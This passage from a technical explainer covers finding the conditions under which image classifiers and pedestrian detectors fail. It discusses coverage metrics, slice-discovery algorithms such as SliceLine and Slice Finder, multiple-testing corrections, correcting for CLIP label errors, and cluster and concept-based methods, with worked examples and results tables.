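In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) extended the work to six small datasets, including measurements of wine and rice. They compared how many of the training data's combinations were missing from the correctly classified cases and from the misclassified ones. The results varied greatly between datasets. Transforming the data to move the classes further apart widened the gap between the two in 10 of 18 comparisons, did not change it significantly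 in five, and narrowed it in three, all of them on the rice data.

Unequal group sizes could explain part of this difference. A classifier with 90% accuracy has nine correct cases for every wrong one, so the wrong cases will contain fewer combinations even if errors are random. The difference did tend to grow with accuracy, as it would if group size contributed to it. Comparing equally large samples of correct and wrong cases would remove the problem.

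Recent results from M³-Test show that pairwise coverage may determine little about how many affected questions a set of tests finds. Wan and Wang tried 64 arrays of 25 tests each, all with complete pairwise coverage. The arrays found between 41% and 61% of Qwen2.5-VL's affected questions, and testing the strongest changes first found more than even the best array.

A covering array can still be a useful starting point for a search. Tuncali and colleagues use one for the discrete settings of a simulated drive, such as vehicle model, and combine it with a search over continuous settings, such as the other vehicles' paths. The search looks for cases that violate a stated requirement, such as that the car must correctly classify another road user within one second of it becoming visible to the lidar. The tests are therefore not limited to the levels the evaluator listed at the start.

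## Searching existing test data for weak combinations

Evaluators often have thousands of test results before they plan any new tests. If the data also record factors such as occlusion and contrast, software can search them for the combinations of levels on which the model does worst. Researchers call this *slice discovery*. With 20 factors of three levels each, there are 60 single levels, 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. A computer can easily count every pair, but larger combinations soon require an algorithm that can rule most of them out before counting them.

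### How a search works

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, give each slice a score that rises with its error rate and falls as the slice gets smaller:

score = *w* × (error ratio − 1) − (1 − *w*) × (size of test set / size of slice − 1)

The error ratio is the slice's error rate divided by the overall error rate. The weight *w* is 0.95 in most of their experiments. The search starts with single levels and adds one condition at a time:

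1. Count the cases and errors at each level. Discard any level with fewer than 32 cases or less than 1% of the test set, and score the rest.
2. Combine the remaining levels into pairs.
3. Before counting a pair, work out the highest score it could have. It cannot contain more cases or more errors than either of its members. If even the highest possible score is negative, or too low for the current list of worst slices, discard the pair and every larger combination that contains it.
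4. Count and score the remaining pairs, update the list, and repeat with triples.

Take the invented detector with 100 pedestrians in each of its eight groups and an overall miss rate of 17.5%. These are the slices with one or more of the three difficult conditions:

| Slice | Pedestrians | Miss rate (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occluded | 400 | 28 | 0.52 |
| Low contrast | 400 | 26.5 | 0.44 |
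| Edge | 400 | 19.5 | 0.06 |
| Occluded, low contrast | 200 | 44 | 1.29 |
| Occluded, edge | 200 | 31 | 0.58 |
| Low contrast, edge | 200 | 29 | 0.47 |
| All three | 100 | 48 | 1.31 |

If the evaluator wants only the worst slice, a triple must score above 1.29, the highest score found after checking the pairs. The triple "occluded, high contrast, edge" contains at most 20 misses, because the detector missed only 20 high-contrast pedestrians at the edge. Even at the minimum size of 32 pedestrians, it would score at most 1.24, so the algorithm discards it without counting. The same rule removes five more of the eight triples, leaving two that both contain occlusion and low contrast.

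This rule never discards a slice that belongs on the list, so the result is exact. It also saves a lot of work. In a 192-million-row dataset from the advertising company Criteo, only 209 of 75.6 million levels were common enough to keep. Pruning works less well when factors are strongly correlated, because combinations of many levels then still cover many rows. For two such datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm stopped at combinations of three or four conditions.

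The weight strongly affects the result. At 0.9 instead of 0.95, the pair of occlusion and low contrast ranks first, with a score of 1.06 against 0.87 for the triple. The published algorithm lists 0.5 as its default, which the paper calls balanced. At that setting no slice can score above zero, because it would have to contain more errors than the whole test set.

The default settings also miss rare but dangerous weaknesses. In the earlier ranking example, 50 of the 10,000 pedestrians were heavily occluded, and the detector missed 60% of them. That slice is below the minimum size of 100, and its score would be negative even without that limit. To find such cases, an evaluator has to lower the minimum size and raise the weight to about 0.99, which also returns more slices that look weak by chance.

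### Slices that are weak by chance

If none of the 20 factors had any effect, about 85 of the 1,710 pairs would still appear significant at the 5% level, as would about 1,500 of the triples. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) points out that even eight independent tests at that level have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each pair has to pass at 0.003%. If the overall miss rate is 10%, a slice of 100 pedestrians would need a miss rate of about 22% to count as weak, compared with 15% for a single test. A slice of 1,000 would need 13.8% instead of 11.6%. The correction protects well against false alarms but misses many real weaknesses in small slices.

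The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* accepts some false alarms and limits their share. The evaluator sorts the *p*-values (each is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the slice were not weak) from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

*p*-value ≤ 5% × rank / number of tests

Every slice up to that rank counts as weak. If 40 slices qualify, about two are likely to be false alarms. The guarantee is not exact because the slices overlap.

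Both corrections need the number of tests in advance. Chung and colleagues' tool, Slice Finder, instead uses *alpha-investing*, which starts with a small amount of allowed error, uses some on each test and regains some with each discovery. An evaluator can therefore keep exploring without deciding beforehand when to stop. In their test on census data, alpha-investing and Benjamini–Hochberg both detected more of the truly weak slices than Bonferroni did.

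Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that a short list of results and a large minimum size make false discoveries unlikely. That is true for large test sets but not for small ones. Suppose a test set has 900 pedestrians, a miss rate of 10% and 20 factors that have no effect on the miss rate. Each pair of levels contains about 100 pedestrians, and the worst of the 1,710 pairs would have a miss rate of about 20% by chance. Its score would be positive, so SliceLine would report it. With 90,000 pedestrians, the worst pair would have a miss rate of about 11% and a score below zero. Keeping the list short does not prevent false discoveries, because the search picks the most extreme results.

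A simple safeguard is to split the test data in two, search one half and test only the ten worst slices on the other. The correction then covers ten tests instead of 1,710. The second half also gives a fair estimate of each miss rate, whereas the search half exaggerates it. In the example with 900 pedestrians, the slice with a 20% miss rate would probably fall to about 10% in the second half. The split should keep all frames from one recording together, or the same pedestrian may appear in both halves. If splitting leaves too few cases of a rare combination, the evaluator needs new images of it.

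### Slices that are weak because of one member

Correcting for chance does not remove slices that are weak because of only one of their factors. If occlusion alone doubles the miss rate, all 57 pairs that combine "occluded" with a level of another factor are likely to be weak. These pairs can pass any correction and would pass again on new data.

Slice Finder deals with this by skipping a combination if some of its conditions already qualify without the others. A slice qualifies if its *effect size* is large enough. Effect size is the gap between the slice's average loss and the average loss of all other cases, relative to how much individual losses vary. If a miss counts as a loss of 1 and a hit as 0, the effect sizes in the invented data are 0.58 for occlusion and 0.49 for low contrast. Both exceed the threshold of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues use in several experiments, so the search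 never examines the pair, even though the detector misses 44% of pedestrians who are both occluded and low in contrast. At a threshold of 0.6, neither factor qualifies alone, so the search goes on to examine the pair and finds it, with an effect size of 0.88.

Keeping all the slices and comparing each pair of factors with each factor on its own is safer. The "occluded, edge" slice has a miss rate of 31%, well above the overall 17.5%. However, the miss rate is 25% for occluded pedestrians at the centre, 8% for visible pedestrians at the edge, and 6% for visible pedestrians at the centre. The interaction is therefore 31 − 25 − 8 + 6 = 4 points, so most of this slice's weakness comes from occlusion. The same calculation for occlusion and low contrast gives 28 points.

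Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Looking for Trouble*, make a similar comparison using Shapley values. They measure a slice's *divergence*, the difference between its result and the overall result, and divide it among the slice's levels. The "occluded, edge" slice has a divergence of 13.5 points, of which 11 go to occlusion and 2.5 to edge location. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) extends the measure to any numerical outcome and lets the evaluator exclude cases where the outcome is meaningless, such as false alarms in a search for low recall.

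In the 2025 study by Gannamaneni and colleagues, the classifier that did poorly on celebrities in hats failed to recognise a person in 5.6% of 202,599 portraits. All seven of the worst slices that their method listed included a hat. By the dataset's labels, the error rate was 44% for people with hats who were not bald, 45% for those with hats and no glasses, and 69% for women in hats. The first two slices are almost the same as "hat" alone, since most people in hats have no visible bald head and no glasses.

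"Women in hats," by contrast, shows a large interaction on the additive scale. The published figures imply an error rate of about 33% for men in hats and about 4% for everyone without a hat. Gender can make only a few points' difference among people without hats, but among people in hats, the error rate is about 36 points higher for women than for men.

### Searching images that have no factor labels

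Most image collections lack the labels that these searches need. Gannamaneni and colleagues generate them in four steps:

1. Choose the factors in advance, such as age, clothing colour and blur, from a description of the conditions in which the system has to work.
2. Cut each pedestrian out of the image and let CLIP choose a level for each factor. Discard very small pedestrians, because they are hard to label and because size would otherwise dominate the results.
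3. Check 60 images per label by hand to estimate how often the label is right.
4. Run SliceLine on single levels and pairs, once with the observed error rates and once with corrected ones, and merge the lists.

They applied this to two street-scene models and one railway model. For each model, the table shows the slice with the highest error rate among its top five.

| Model | Dataset | Overall error rate (%) | Slice | Corrected error rate (%) |
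|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100k | 5.7 | occluded, not blurry | 22.1 |
| SETR | Cityscapes | 1.5 | adult, dark skin | 10.5 |
| Panoptic-FCN | RailSem19 | 64.4 | young, dark skin | 100 |

These slices use words that a safety engineer understands and can act on. How far to trust them depends on the labels.

### How label errors change the slices

Wrong labels can hide a weak slice, as they did for women in hats when CLIP supplied the labels. If labelling errors are unrelated to the tested model's errors, the evaluator can reverse the effect:

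corrected error rate = (*q* × error rate with the label − (1 − *p*) × error rate without it) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

Here *p* is the share of images with the label that should have it, and *q* is the share of images without the label that should not. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9 for occlusion, true miss rates of 28% for occluded images and 7% for the rest would be measured as 23.8% and 9.1%. The formula recovers the 28% from these measured rates.

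Label errors shrink interactions more than main effects. If the factors are independent, each main effect is multiplied by its own factor's *p* + *q* − 1, and the interaction between two factors is multiplied by the product of their two values. If contrast were labeled as accurately as occlusion, occlusion's main effect would fall from 21 points to 14.7 and its interaction with contrast would fall from 28 points to 13.7, making the interaction look smaller than the main effect.

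Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the correction on artificial tables with nine factors and known weaknesses. When most labels were wrong, the uncorrected search found only a few of the roughly 30 weak slices. Merging in the corrected results recovered most of them but also added more false ones. On the portraits, the worst uncorrected slice was "hat, pale skin", which resulted from CLIP labelling pale skin poorly. The method discarded this slice because the pale-skin label was too unreliable.

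The correction becomes unstable when *p* + *q* is close to 1. For blur in BDD100k, the two shares were 0.71 and 0.48, so the correction divides by 0.19, which turns each percentage point of observed difference between blurry and sharp pedestrians into about five. Each share comes from only 60 images, and errors of a typical size could put this multiplier anywhere from about four to ten. "Not blurry" appears in all five of the worst slices for this model. There is no obvious reason why sharp pedestrians would be harder to detect, so the correction may have created much of that result.

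The railway slice is even less certain. CLIP was right for 42% of the people it labelled "young" and 56% of those it labelled "dark skin". If those errors are independent, only about a quarter of the people with both labels fit both. The slice's corrected error rate of 100% also appears to be capped, because the performance gap the paper reports for it implies a rate of 110%.

The problem with the Cityscapes slice is that labelling errors and model errors are probably linked. CLIP's "dark skin" label was right 55% of the time there, and the paper notes that many Cityscapes scenes are rather grey. If CLIP tends to label people in shade as dark-skinned, and the model also does worse in shade, the search will report skin colour even if the cause is lighting, which was not one of the factors. There may still be a real difference between skin colours, but an evaluator would need reliable human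 labels and a comparison under the same lighting to find out.

### Clusters and written hypotheses

Earlier methods for images did not use predefined factors. Domino, from 2022, represents each image as a list of numbers computed by CLIP, groups images that are similar and produce similar errors, and looks for a sentence that fits each group. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran it on the celebrity portraits. The worst group it found contained 11,726 images and 64% of the model's errors, and its descriptions included "a photo of the vocalist person". This result would not help an engineer decide which images to collect. Another method, SVM FD, described its group as people wearing hats, which is correct but leaves out gender.

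Clustering works better when failures have distinct causes. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 ways of grouping failed images from six systems, including driver drowsiness detection. They created failures with known causes, such as poor lighting. With the best methods, an average of 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared a cause, and the clusters covered 96.7% of the causes. An engineer still has to inspect each cluster and identify what its images have in common. The clusters also contain no successes for comparison, so if most of the failures are dark images, that may only be because most images in the test set are dark.

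*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from written descriptions of possible weaknesses. A language model proposes some from general knowledge, such as "bicycle at night", and others from captions of the test images. A vision-language model then rates how well each object fits each description, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a description if errors become more frequent as the rating rises. Descriptions can express relationships that a list of labels cannot, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a dumpster that looks like a truck. The dumpster example is a false alarm, a kind of error that searches by occlusion or distance usually leave out.

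To test the method, three researchers defined 42 kinds of error, 21 for object detection and 21 for segmentation, in about 12,000 images. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these errors. The detection results below compare GH-ESD with HiBug2, which labels each object and searches combinations of labels. *Precision@10* is the share of the ten best-fitting objects that belong to a known weak slice.

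| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@10 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Slices proposed | 102 | 3,666 |
| Proposed slices that match a known one | 74% | 36% |
| Known slices found | 90% | 71% |

A much shorter list with more correct entries is an advantage, although a language model judged the matches in the last two rows. The benchmark is also easier than real test data because Zhang and colleagues replaced every model error outside the defined slices with the correct answer, leaving no scattered errors to produce false patterns.

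That matters because chance alone can satisfy the method's main check. The check calculates the trend between rating and error in many small groups of objects and keeps the steepest. With ordinary scattered errors, at least one group will nearly always show a rising trend. A stricter version that tests rank correlations performed about as well, with or without the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, so evaluators should prefer it.

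### From where a model fails to why

If a slice is still weak on new data with reliable labels, it shows where the model fails, but several explanations remain possible. For example, the model may have trouble with women in hats because their hats are larger on average, or because similar training pictures were labelled "bride" instead of "person". Matching each woman with a man in a similar hat would help separate these explanations.

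Retraining provides some evidence about the cause. After finding that detectors performed poorly on bicycles partly hidden by a person, Zhang and colleagues gave similar training images extra weight. Average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary retraining on all bicycle images. This suggests that the slice of partly hidden bicycles was worth finding, but giving extra weight to an equal number of randomly chosen bicycle images would show how much of the gain depended on the slice.

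*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts named properties of an image and then chooses a class from those predictions alone, so those properties help explain its errors. The method identifies the properties that most influence wrong answers, groups the misclassified images by their predicted values for those properties, and reports which properties define each group.

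They tested it on four datasets with known weaknesses. In the table, purity is the share of a found group that belongs to the matching known slice. The results are for models that learned properties and classes together. Each rival figure is the best result among five other methods.

| Dataset | Precision@10 | Best rival | Purity | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
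| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

The method can distinguish two kinds of failure. In some groups, the model gets a property wrong, such as reading a handwritten 3 as a 2. In others, it gets all the reported properties right but still chooses the wrong class, usually because the combination was rare in training. In the MNIST-Sum task, for example, the model had to add two digits, and 90% of the training images showing two 1s were red. The model recognised both digits in the other 10% but often got the sum wrong. Adding pictures of two 1s in other colours should help, but simply adding more pictures of the digit 1 probably would not.

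This explanation applies only to the concept bottleneck model, because an ordinary pedestrian detector does not make its decisions through a list of labeled properties. Training the concept bottleneck model requires labels for every relevant property, and a property missing from the list cannot appear in the explanation.
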